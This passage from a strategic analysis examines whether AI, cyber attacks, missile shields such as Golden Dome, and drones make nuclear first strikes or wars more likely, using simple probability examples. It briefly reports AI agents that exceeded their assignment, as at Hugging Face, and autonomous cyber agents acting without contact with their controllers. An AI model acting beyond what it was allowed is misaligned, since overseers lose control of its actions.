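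*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 other claims about it. Lohn finds no single answer to which side AI will help. He argues that defenders have most to gain from installing software fixes faster. Installing a fix usually takes much longer than writing it, because an update can interrupt a service or break other software, so AI that tested updates would help more than AI that wrote them faster. Small organisations might benefit most, since AI could handle routine precautions they have no staff for.

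### Why cyber attacks reward early use

A missile not fired this month will usually still work next month, but access to a rival's network may not last that long. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance each week of losing its access because the defender repairs the flaw, replaces the equipment or discovers the intruder. After 13 weeks, the attacker has about an even chance of still having access. If AI helps the defender and raises the weekly risk to 20 per cent, that chance falls below 6 per cent. The attacker may then feel that it has to use its access early in a crisis or not at all.

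Surprise matters too, since a defender that gets a warning can disconnect its computers or switch to backups. Blinding an enemy makes striking first less dangerous, but the damage is often temporary, so the attacker must strike before the enemy recovers. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces used, about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

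Withers argues that cyber attacks played a fairly small part in the invasion because the most sophisticated ones take months to prepare, which makes them hard to fit to a military timetable. If AI cut the preparation to hours, they would be much more useful to an invading army, and he warns that this could make a first strike more practical. Lohn describes an opposing effect, in which an attacker that could break in at will would not need to plant anything in advance or hurry to use its access. Both effects seem likely. Fast access would remove the fear of losing a particular way in, but it would also increase what an attacker could gain by moving first and leave the victim less time to notice the preparations.

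Cyber attacks may sometimes replace more violent ones. Lohn notes that states have mostly responded to cyber attacks with their own, and occasionally with arrests or sanctions. But most of the attacks they were responding to had limited effects, so these responses are weak evidence of how a government would respond to an attack on its nuclear forces.

### Anonymity as protection from retaliation

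An attacker also escapes retaliation, without having to destroy any weapons, if its victim cannot tell who attacked. If an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and retaliation would do it 50 of harm, the attacker expects to gain as long as the victim has less than a 20 per cent chance of identifying and punishing it. If retaliation would do 1,000 of harm, that chance must be below 1 per cent. Anonymity is therefore much better protection for small attacks than for catastrophic ones, which would bring heavier retaliation.

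*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models a situation in which several states might attack and the victim has imperfect evidence about which of them did. The victim wants to punish only the actual attacker.

One state's aggression can then protect others from retaliation. Suppose the victim suspects A and B and will retaliate only if it is at least 70 per cent sure who attacked. Its evidence is three times as likely to point to the culprit as to the other suspect. If A and B seemed equally likely beforehand, evidence against B makes the victim 75 per cent sure that B is guilty, and it retaliates. But if A is so aggressive that the victim thought it 80 per cent likely to be the culprit beforehand, the same evidence leaves the victim only 43 per cent sure that B is guilty, which is too low for it to retaliate. B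 therefore faces less risk of retaliation and has reason to become more aggressive too.

Better evidence of who attacked can weaken deterrence. Suppose the evidence against a suspect always leaves the victim 75 per cent sure, and the victim always retaliates. New forensic methods then make the victim 95 per cent sure in half of these cases and 55 per cent sure in the other half. If 55 per cent is not sure enough to retaliate, the victim now retaliates only half the time, and attackers have less to fear. Some improvements strengthen deterrence in the model, such as reducing false alarms. Committing in advance to a retaliation policy also helps, though the best policy is not always to retaliate more readily.

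Lohn thinks AI could make it easier or harder to identify who launched a cyber attack. AI might connect scattered clues in time for a government to act on them. But attackers who used the same AI tools would leave similar traces, and a state could tell an AI system to imitate another country's hackers. The victim would still have political clues, such as who had a motive.

A state that anonymously disabled a rival's command system before a nuclear first strike would still reveal itself when it launched its missiles. Anonymity might be more useful to a third country that wanted to set two rivals against each other. If American command computers failed during a crisis with China, many Americans would probably blame China, whoever was responsible.

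### Could a cyber attack stop the order to retaliate?

A spy can steal a secret through a single way in, but an attacker that wants to prevent retaliation has to block every route the order to retaliate might take, because the defender needs only one that works. If there are four independent routes and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, it has only about a 66 per cent chance of blocking all four. If the attacker would lose 1,000 from retaliation and 10 from the attack itself, the prize for success would have to be worth about 539 to justify a first strike, compared with about 122 if there were only one route.

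The routes may share a weakness. If they all depended on the same faulty program, the attacker's chance of blocking all four might be close to 90 per cent. Mixing old and new equipment gives some protection against this. Until 2019 the United States used eight-inch floppy disks in one of the systems that carry launch orders. Old equipment is often hard to reach from outside, though repairing it can also be difficult.

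In October 2010, a hardware fault cut off launch officers in Wyoming from 50 missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for close to an hour. The air force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft as a backup.

Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Other states could delegate the decision to retaliate to commanders or automate part of it. The break would also have to last until the attacker had destroyed the missiles. In six hours, the attacker might destroy missiles in silos, but not those on submarines it had not found.

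The attacker could not be confident in advance that its plan would work. It could not test the whole attack on the real system without risking discovery. The defender might have changed its software, kept a backup the attacker had never seen, or found the intruder and fed it false information. Making many attempts at once helps against ordinary targets. With ten independent attempts that each have a 20 per cent chance of success, an attacker has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are less useful when every link has to fail at the same time, and each one gives the defender another chance to notice.

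AI might help an attacker operate inside an isolated network. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows. According to Withers, it also took years of intelligence work, because its makers had to program the sabotage in advance. An AI agent could adapt to what it found without contacting its controllers, and such contact is one way defenders discover intruders. But the agent would have to run on the victim's computers. Lohn points out that it might have too little computing power there to work well, and that a more powerful agent would be hard to hide.

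Governments have acknowledged using cyber operations to support attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command had supported the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. After American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas in January 2026, Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped to create a path for their aircraft. He did not explain in either case what the cyber operators had done or how much it had mattered.

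The United States evidently trusts cyber operations enough to use them in raids that depend on surprise. A raid can still succeed if the cyber operation partly fails, because aircraft can bomb any radar that is still working, but a state that attacked a large nuclear power might not survive a partial failure. A cyber attack alone is therefore unlikely to prevent such a power from retaliating. It would be more useful alongside missile strikes and missile defences, where even partial disruption could reduce the number of warheads that got through.

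### When spying looks like preparation

Governments have good reasons to spy on a rival's nuclear command system, including to learn whether the rival is about to attack. But spying and sabotage often require the same access, and Lohn notes that the intruder may not have decided which to do. Withers reports that Chinese hackers have broken into American civilian infrastructure, and that US intelligence agencies believe they are preparing for disruptive attacks in a major crisis. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has had a policy of staying inside adversaries' networks so that it can disrupt attacks before they begin. A rival that found American software in its networks could easily take it as preparation for an attack too.

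Finding a rival's software in a command network is more alarming when such spying is rare. Suppose a government in a crisis thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is about to attack, and would strike first if it thought the chance was above 60 per cent. It then finds the rival's software in its command network. A rival about to attack would have put it there 90 per cent of the time. If a rival with no plan to attack would have done so 60 per cent of the time, simply to spy, the government's estimate rises only to 27 per cent. If that figure is 10 per cent instead, the estimate rises to 69 per cent and the government strikes. An agreement to stay out of nuclear command systems would remove this danger if both sides kept it. If they sometimes broke it, each discovery could be more frightening than it would be with no agreement.

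The discovery may also lower the government's threshold for striking, since it might not be able to give the launch order later.

A conventional war could cause the same fear. In a 2018 article on the vulnerability of command systems, Acton warned that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. An enemy might attack them to help its conventional missiles get past American defences, and leaders in Washington might fear that it was trying to hide a nuclear attack.

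AI agents could make intrusions more common and their purpose harder to judge. An agent sent to spy might do more than its government intended, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and the victim would have trouble telling whether the government had ordered it. Lohn suggests that investigators could test a captured agent to learn when it would cause damage. Such tests might help explain an attack afterwards but would offer little reassurance during a crisis, because the agent's owners could probably send other copies new instructions.

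## Would a missile shield make its owner bolder?

An attacker that could not find every weapon or block every launch order would need a way to stop the missiles fired in retaliation. A shield might also affect a crisis in which its owner never strikes first, because a government that expects to lose less in a nuclear war may take more risks.

President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence in December 2002 partly to make the United States bolder. Donald Rumsfeld, his defence secretary, had argued that without one, small hostile states could use "nuclear blackmail" to keep the United States from opposing aggression. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) models how such a shield would affect a crisis between the United States and a small nuclear state.

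### How much risk will a government accept?

Powell starts from Schelling's idea of "threats that leave something to chance". A government cannot believably threaten a deliberate nuclear attack that would cause its own destruction, but it can take steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control, such as starting a limited war. Both sides run this risk until one finds it too high and backs down.

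Powell gives a formula for resolve, the most risk a state will accept in order to prevail. Let w be the value of prevailing, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster. If a state could be sure of prevailing by running a risk r, standing firm would be worth w(1 − r) − dr, and backing down would be worth −s. The two are equal when r is

(w + s) / (w + d)

A shield with effectiveness e removes that share of the harm, so the state behaves as if its resolve were

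(w + s) / (w + (1 − e)d)

Powell calls this effective resolve. If w and s are both 10 and d is 180, effective resolve is about 11 per cent without a shield, 20 per cent with a shield that is 50 per cent effective, and 71 per cent with one that is 90 per cent effective. Most of the increase comes when the shield is already highly effective. At 95 per cent, the reported design requirement for the American system against a small attack, the expected harm from a launch would be 9. This government would lose 10 by submitting, so it would rather face a certain launch.

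Governments usually back down well before the risk reaches the limit of their resolve, because they may run a risk and still lose. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent faces an opponent equally likely to be more or less resolute, and backs down once the risk reaches about 1.5 per cent. Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the loser also pays. A state that knows it is the less resolute one has no reason to bid, so dangerous crises occur only when each side thinks the other may give way first.

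### Why a better shield can mean more danger

In Powell's main case, the small state is probably more resolute than the United States, which is 90 per cent confident that its rival's resolve is at least 10 per cent. Without a shield, the United States seldom pushes a crisis far, and the chance of a nuclear attack is small.

As the shield improves, the United States intervenes more often and holds out longer, and the rival becomes more likely to yield. These effects are slight until the shield is very good. It also becomes less clear which side would outlast the other, so more crises reach a dangerous point. The chance of a nuclear attack on the United States rises, and it falls below its original level only when the shield is virtually flawless. The chance that a weapon gets through also rises, peaks when the shield is already very effective, and then declines.

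The owner can end up in more danger even if it knows exactly how good its shield is. Suppose the government in the example above could prevail by running a 15 per cent risk of a nuclear launch, and that backing down would be worth −10.

| Shield's effectiveness | Expected value of standing firm | Best choice | Chance of being hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −18.5 | Back down | 0 |
| 50% | −5 | Stand firm | 7.5% |
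| 90% | 5.8 | Stand firm | 1.5% |

With either shield, the government does better on average by standing firm, so it accepts some danger of a nuclear strike that it would otherwise have avoided. The danger rises because the government enters confrontations that it used to stay out of. This happens even though the highest chance of a hit that it would accept in order to prevail falls, from 11 per cent without a shield to 10 per cent with the first shield and 7 per cent with the second. Overconfidence, which Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter had warned about, would add to the danger.

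The result assumes that both sides regard nuclear disaster as worse than giving way, and that their actions can raise the risk of an unintended launch. In the model, a state chooses when to quit but not how quickly the risk grows, which leaves out a confident government that presses its demands while taking care to avoid accidents. The model also leaves out a rival that builds more missiles in response to the shield. If the shield's owner were already clearly the more resolute side, the shield would probably make that clearer, and the danger would not necessarily rise.

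Powell describes his numbers as suggestive only, so his model gives better evidence that a mediocre shield can increase the danger than it does about how good a shield must be before the danger declines. The model also suggests a limit to the owner's boldness. Powell expects a small state's weapons to deter an American attempt to overthrow its rulers unless the shield is almost perfect, because those rulers will run great risks to stay in power.

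### When a modest shield matters most

Powell models crises that get out of control, in which neither side tries to disarm the other. Between large nuclear powers, a shield also affects the incentive to strike first. Kent and Thaler added missile defences to the RAND stability index and found that a nationwide defence on either side generally eroded first-strike stability.

A shield with a limited number of interceptors works much better against a weakened retaliation than against a full attack. Suppose a rival has 400 warheads and the shield has 80 interceptors. The owner fires two at each warhead it engages, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, so the shield stops about 30 of the 40 warheads it can engage. If the rival attacks first with all 400, about 370 still arrive. If the owner strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of them, 40 are left and only about 10 arrive. The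 shield reduces the number of warheads that land by less than 8 per cent in the first case and by 75 per cent in the second. It therefore gives the owner more reason to strike first, because it greatly reduces the damage from retaliation but barely reduces the damage from being attacked first.

Kent and Thaler thought there might be a level of defence that could handle accidental launches, unauthorised launches and attacks by smaller powers without undermining stability between the superpowers, though the first phase of the American plan at the time seemed to exceed it. That level may be hard to find today. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) cites an estimate that an unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine could involve 16 missiles and about 100 warheads. A shield that could stop those could also stop 100 warheads that had survived a first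 strike. A country that expected 500 to survive would keep most of its deterrent, but one that expected 60 to survive could lose all of it. Some advocates of limited defence even list a "ragged retaliation", launched with what remains after a first strike, among the attacks it should stop.

A shield that an enemy can destroy creates a further problem, since it may protect only the side that strikes first. Kent and DeValk (1986) conclude in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* that the superpowers could, under the right conditions, move to strong defences without a period in which either was greatly tempted to strike first. This would be less likely if the defences were vulnerable, or if both sides kept building weapons that could destroy silos and did not make their own forces harder to destroy. Kent and Thaler later added that both sides would need effective bombers,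 which could presumably still retaliate by flying under a shield built to stop missiles.

Defending weapons instead of cities has the opposite effect, because more of the defender's missiles survive an attack and the attacker suffers more in return. According to *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise*, the Nixon administration approved a missile defence system in 1969 mainly to protect US retaliatory forces. The United States mothballed it after signing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union.

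### Protection against punishment

A shield could still help peace by making its owner less afraid. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, by the economists Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), separates the wish to attack for gain from the wish to attack before the other side does. In its model, weapons always help to deter attack if each state knows exactly how the other sees the situation. They do not always help under strategic risk, when the two states assess the situation differently and neither can be sure what the other will do.

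*Defensive weapons and defensive alliances* (2009), by the same economists, applies this reasoning to shields. A shield protects its owner from a surprise attack, which reduces the need to preempt, but it also protects an aggressor from retaliation. The net effect is ambiguous in general and probably harmful when governments care a lot about the future.

The shield's effect on its owner's willingness to attack depends on how patient the owner is. If the rival is going to attack this year, the two states will be in conflict in later years whatever the owner does now, so the shield affects the owner's choice only by reducing the damage from this year's attack. If the rival would have stayed peaceful, an attack by the owner could start years of conflict, and the shield reduces the damage in each of them. Suppose the shield prevents 20 units of damage in a surprise attack and 5 in each year of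 retaliation, and that the rival is equally likely to attack or stay peaceful. For a government that looks only one year ahead, the 20 outweighs the 5, so the shield makes it less ready to attack. A government that expects ten years of retaliation counts 50 units of prevented damage, so the shield makes it readier to attack.

This argument applies better to rivals that could go on hurting each other for years than to a nuclear war that might be over in a day. Its broader point holds for both, because a shield protects its owner no matter who started the war. Allies, by contrast, can agree to help a member only if it did not start the war.

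### Could AI make interceptors cheaper than missiles?

Whether a shield can be good enough to matter depends partly on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, so the attacker can outbuild the shield.

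Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this. By the mid-2030s, AI might do most of the design, analysis and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, cutting the hardware's cost by a factor of ten. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender could counter each dollar the rival spent on missiles by spending ten cents on interceptors.

But that example needs a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would bring the price down to $1 million, which only equals the price of the missile.

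Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve by automating office work. In the accounts Pimpale cites from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut their spending on manufacturing and launches by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks much of that spending could shrink too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker must recover research and testing costs from few sales.

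Mass production weakens this argument. Spreading $10 billion of development over 100 interceptors adds $100 million to the price of each, but spreading it over 30,000 adds only about $330,000. In a large shield, research would therefore add little to the cost of each interceptor, and most of the rest would be materials and manufacturing, where AI without robots helps least.

Testing also takes time and hardware. Simulations can improve a design, but they cannot show how an interceptor will perform against decoys the enemy has kept secret. Lamb and Grego note that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years. It has not yet shown that any of its systems can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

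Decoys are cheap as well. Suppose each $1 million missile carries ten decoys that cost $10,000 each, and the defender cannot tell them from the warhead. The attacker pays $1.1 million, and the defender needs 11 interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, these cost $1.1 million, so the decoys wipe out the shield's ten-to-one cost advantage. AI that could pick out the warhead would restore the advantage, but the attacker could use AI to design better decoys.

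Pimpale's argument also requires the rival's costs to stay where they are. If interceptors fell to $1 million while the rival used slightly older AI to build missiles for $200,000, each interceptor would cost five times as much as a missile. The leader would need to stay far ahead while it built, tested and deployed the system. The rival would also start with an arsenal it had already paid for.

If a first strike would destroy nine out of ten of a rival's missiles, the rival has to build ten for one to survive. Each surviving missile then costs the rival $10 million, the same as an interceptor at the original price. This comparison leaves out the cost of the first strike, but it shows that a shield too expensive to stop a full attack could be affordable for stopping the missiles that survive a first strike. This is the role Pimpale gives the shield. AI is therefore more likely to make a shield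 useful to an attacker than to protect a country regardless of who strikes first.

### Golden Dome

The United States is now trying to build a much larger shield. An executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks from any adversary, including Russia and China, and the programme became known as Golden Dome.

The first stage is more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its priority was to stop a rogue state's attack or "a coercive decapitation", meaning a surprise strike on American leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this stage would mostly link existing systems by 2028. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors,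 and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

Defence against a decapitation strike, an attack on a country's leadership, could be stabilising because it helps the United States to retaliate. But a rival would have trouble knowing that the same interceptors would not protect American cities from its retaliation after an American first strike.

Interceptors in orbit are meant to hit a missile in the three to five minutes while its engines are burning, before it can release decoys. Because satellites in low orbit keep moving, only a few are close enough at any moment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system meeting the aims of the executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 60 per cent spent on the space-based interceptors. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the estimate assumes 7,800 satellites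 that cost an average of $22 million each and last about five years. Together they could engage only ten intercontinental missiles at once.

That comes to 780 satellites, or about $17 billion, for each missile in a simultaneous launch. If an extra missile cost a rival $100 million, the defender would have to spend about 170 times as much to counter it, and still 17 times as much if the price of satellites fell tenfold. The number needed could be higher. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, reports that a panel of the American Physical Society put it at 1,600 or more interceptors for each modern solid-fuel missile. Cheaper satellite launches would not help much, because launches make up less than 5 per cent of the cost of the space layer.

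The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years. Guetlein says outside analysts have misunderstood its design, which is mostly secret. The Pentagon's estimate may also be lower than the CBO's because it plans a smaller system or expects other budgets to pay for part of it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that Guetlein hopes AI and directed energy will reduce the "cost per kill".

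Funding may determine how much of the shield gets built. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon still aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028, and that the command system has passed several tests. In November, Senate appropriators proposed to add $9.4 billion for the coming year, after the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a separate budget process. They also called for an independent cost estimate.

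Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Both already have enough missiles to overwhelm the system that CBO costed, though CBO thinks they might still build more to be sure. Russia began preparing for better American defences long before Golden Dome. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

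On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates.

### Should the United States abandon mutual vulnerability?

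For decades American governments have left the country open to a large Russian or Chinese attack. NIPP (2025), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, explains why. A rival might build more weapons to overcome a large shield, or strike first in a crisis for fear that a protected United States would feel confident enough to attack.

In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Heritage Foundation, 2026), Peters argues that this policy should end because mutual vulnerability gives hostile governments a say in whether the United States survives, and because two of them could combine against it. Suppose a country has 400 silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each one. A rival with 600 warheads can destroy at most 300 silos, but two such rivals together have enough warheads to destroy all 400.

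Peters also thinks a shield would discourage small nuclear attacks. Without one, an enemy could fire a handful of missiles at the United States and hope for a restrained reply. A shield would force the enemy to fire dozens or hundreds to be sure of hitting anything, and since that would almost certainly bring massive retaliation, he expects it to fire none. CBO says a defence that works against small raids could instead encourage an enemy to launch a large attack. Peters is probably right about an enemy that wants only to send a warning, but one that already expects to lose everything might choose the larger attack.

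The two-against-one argument shows that the United States needs forces that can survive a combined attack, but not that it must defend its cities. Peters himself calls such forces the ultimate stabilising factor. A second enemy adds warheads, but these are of little use against submarines that neither enemy can find. More submarines at sea, or interceptors around silos and command posts, would address the same danger without weakening anyone else's ability to retaliate.

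Peters points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the first 15 years of the Cold War, despite its nuclear advantage. But attacking would have been risky throughout that period, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a state with a shield it trusts would behave. Peters also denies that missile defences cause arms races, and quotes Harold Brown, a former defence secretary: "When we build, they build, when we stop, they build." Putin's new weapons are evidence against Peters's view if we take Putin's explanation for them at face value. Still, Russia and China have other reasons to arm, and they were adding missiles while American defences remained small.

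Peters and Powell agree more than their conclusions suggest. Peters wants enemies to believe that a shield would make American leaders more willing to defend their allies and even to use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances. Powell's model predicts the same boldness and that it would sometimes work. But Peters expects enemies to see the change and back away, whereas in Powell's model some of them stand firm because they can't tell whether the shield has made the United States the more resolute side. Peters accepts that a state with both a secure second strike and the ability to disarm a rival might look highly threatening, and that stability among three powers may require political agreement as well as weapons.

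## Do autonomous weapons and faster decisions make attacks more likely?

Drones and other uncrewed weapons protect only the soldiers who would otherwise carry out an attack, whereas a missile shield would protect a whole country from retaliation. Uncrewed weapons might still make governments readier to use force, because voters notice when soldiers die. AI could separately raise the risk of war by leaving governments less time to work out whether they are under attack.

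### Force without casualties

Suppose a government values the likely result of a raid at 10. It subtracts 7 for the expected expense and diplomatic trouble, and another 5 for expected public anger over dead soldiers, so it does not attack. If using drones removes that anger, the raid has a net value of 3 and the government goes ahead. Drones would not change its decision if it valued the result at 5 or 20, so they make a raid more likely only when the expected casualties would otherwise have prevented it.

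The political scientist James Igoe Walsh tested how casualties and the use of drones affect public support for using force. According to Lawfare, he recruited 1,248 Americans online and randomly gave each one version of an invented news story. In the results, published in The American Prospect, support fell when the story described military casualties and rose noticeably when drones were used to avoid them. The prospect of civilian deaths lowered support most, which surprised Walsh. His respondents were not a random sample of Americans, but polls from the same decade also suggest that drones were popular. Political Violence at a Glance reported during the 2016 presidential campaign that average approval of American drone strikes had stayed at 60 per cent or higher.

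In later experiments, described in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke found effects that they call "important but nuanced". McDonald and Walsh (2020) argue that such research may overstate the effects of drones, because leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would be in unusual danger. Those conflicts would then differ from others in more than the weapon used.

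Governments have sometimes used the absence of casualties among their own troops to avoid political limits on using force. American law requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya, which used both drones and crewed aircraft, did not count as hostilities, partly because American troops faced so little risk. The United States also carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan over about fourteen years without Congress voting on a war there. Both cases support the view that sparing soldiers makes force politically easier to use. But the targets could do little to the United States in return, so the cases are much weaker evidence about attacks on a strong rival.

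### When a drone is shot down

Drones may make individual clashes less dangerous. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes and then cancelled them, saying killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals also responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

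Governments may therefore send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and their opponents may shoot at them more readily. Milder reactions to each loss reduce the overall risk of a wider fight only if clashes do not become too common. If a country loses one crewed aircraft a year, and that loss has a 10 per cent chance of starting a wider fight, the yearly risk is 10 per cent. If it instead loses eight drones a year, each with a 1 per cent chance, the risk is about 8 per cent, but with 20 losses it rises to about 18 per cent.

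Even when an attack puts none of the attacker's crew at risk, the victim can retaliate elsewhere. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

Sending machines instead of soldiers may also make a government's threats less convincing. A government that risks its own soldiers shows that it cares about the outcome, while one that sends only machines might give up when losses mount. Amy Zegart, who surveyed foreign military officers about this, argues that the reverse can be true in a long conflict, because a threat is easier to believe if the government making it can afford to carry it out for years. Both effects are plausible. Drones are probably a poor sign that a government would accept a major war, but a better sign that it can keep up a small one.

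### Do drones favour the attacker?

In Ukraine, small drones have made it very hard to advance. By 2025 they were causing most of the casualties at the front, and any vehicle within about 15 kilometres of it was in danger. If only one in 20 drones disables a tank, and each drone costs $500, disabling a tank worth several million dollars takes $10,000 worth of drones. Drones are most dangerous to troops crossing open ground, which attackers have to do more often than defenders. Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, with enormous losses. By Fearon's test, which treats long wars of attrition as a sign of strong defence, drones have favoured the defender in this war.

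In 2020, Azerbaijan used drones to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences and won a war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days. Armenia had few comparable drones and little protection against them. As with Germany's early lead in using tanks, the victory showed that Azerbaijan was stronger, not that drones help attackers in general.

Drones help an attacker more when the targets are valuable and cannot move in time. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from wooden cabins on trucks parked near Russian air bases. Ukraine said they hit 41 aircraft and did $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that they hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, and independent analysts could confirm from satellite images that roughly a dozen were destroyed or damaged. Even by the lowest figures, the damage far exceeded the price of the drones. If each drone cost $5,000,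 all 117 cost less than $600,000, although that leaves out a year and a half of secret preparation.

The aircraft included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so the raid showed that a country without a nuclear arsenal can destroy part of a rival's. Russia's submarines and missiles were untouched, so Ukraine did not come close to disarming it. Under its published policy, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that could disrupt its nuclear retaliation, but it replied with conventional missiles and drones. That is some evidence that a limited attack on nuclear forces need not lead to nuclear war, though Russian leaders might have reacted differently if they had thought a larger attack was coming.

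The raid depended on surprise, and aircraft on an open airfield are much easier targets once an enemy can reach them. Both sides therefore have an advantage if they strike first, even if neither can take ground from the other. Autonomy could increase that advantage. Operators in Ukraine usually steer each drone over a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and a force with 1,000 trained operators can fly only about 1,000 such drones at once. Drones that find their own targets would remove both limits.

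A war over Taiwan would differ from the one in Ukraine. A Chinese invasion force would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of water in ships that are large, slow and easy to see, which should help a defender with many drones. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to gain time for other forces to arrive. But the small drones that dominate the front in Ukraine fly only 10 or 20 kilometres. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, concluded that year that the United States would need a mix of drones, including some with much longer range. China also makes far more drones than any other country and could use them to exhaust Taiwan's air defences.

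Ukraine can bring in replacements across its land borders with friendly countries, whereas Taiwan might have to fight with whatever it had stored. If Taiwan's drones are spread out and well hidden, they could deter an invasion, and China would gain little by attacking them first. But if Taiwan keeps them in a few warehouses, a surprise attack could destroy much of the island's defence in an hour.

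### Less time to decide

A nuclear-armed state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack can plan to fire them on warning of an attack. Suppose enemy missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need 10 minutes to detect and assess them, and crews need 8 minutes to receive an order and launch. That leaves the leaders 12 minutes to decide. If the missiles come from a nearby submarine and take 15 minutes, the leaders have no time to decide. The state could then let commanders fire without further permission, or automate some of these steps.

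The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once officials had switched it on, the system monitored radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision. Accounts differ about the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

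Perimeter was meant to wait for an explosion, which is much stronger evidence of an attack than a signal from a satellite. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system indicated incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned and did not report an attack to his superiors.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If leaders in a crisis think the daily chance is 1 per cent, the same alarm makes them 99 per cent sure. But they may well be overestimating the danger, and if the true daily chance is one in 100,000, the alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being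 real. Launch on warning is therefore most dangerous when leaders already fear an attack, which is also when they would most want to rely on it.

People can catch false alarms, but automation bias makes them worse at it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites experiments in which people used a very reliable automated aid to monitor a system. They did worse than people with no aid because they missed events the aid did not flag and followed its recommendations even when better evidence contradicted them.

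Better software may not make up for this. Suppose a warning centre has one false alarm a year and its officers catch 99 per cent of them. The chance that at least one gets past them in 40 years is about 33 per cent. If they come to trust the system and catch only 90 per cent, the chance rises to over 98 per cent. AI would then have to cut false alarms tenfold to bring the risk back to its original level.

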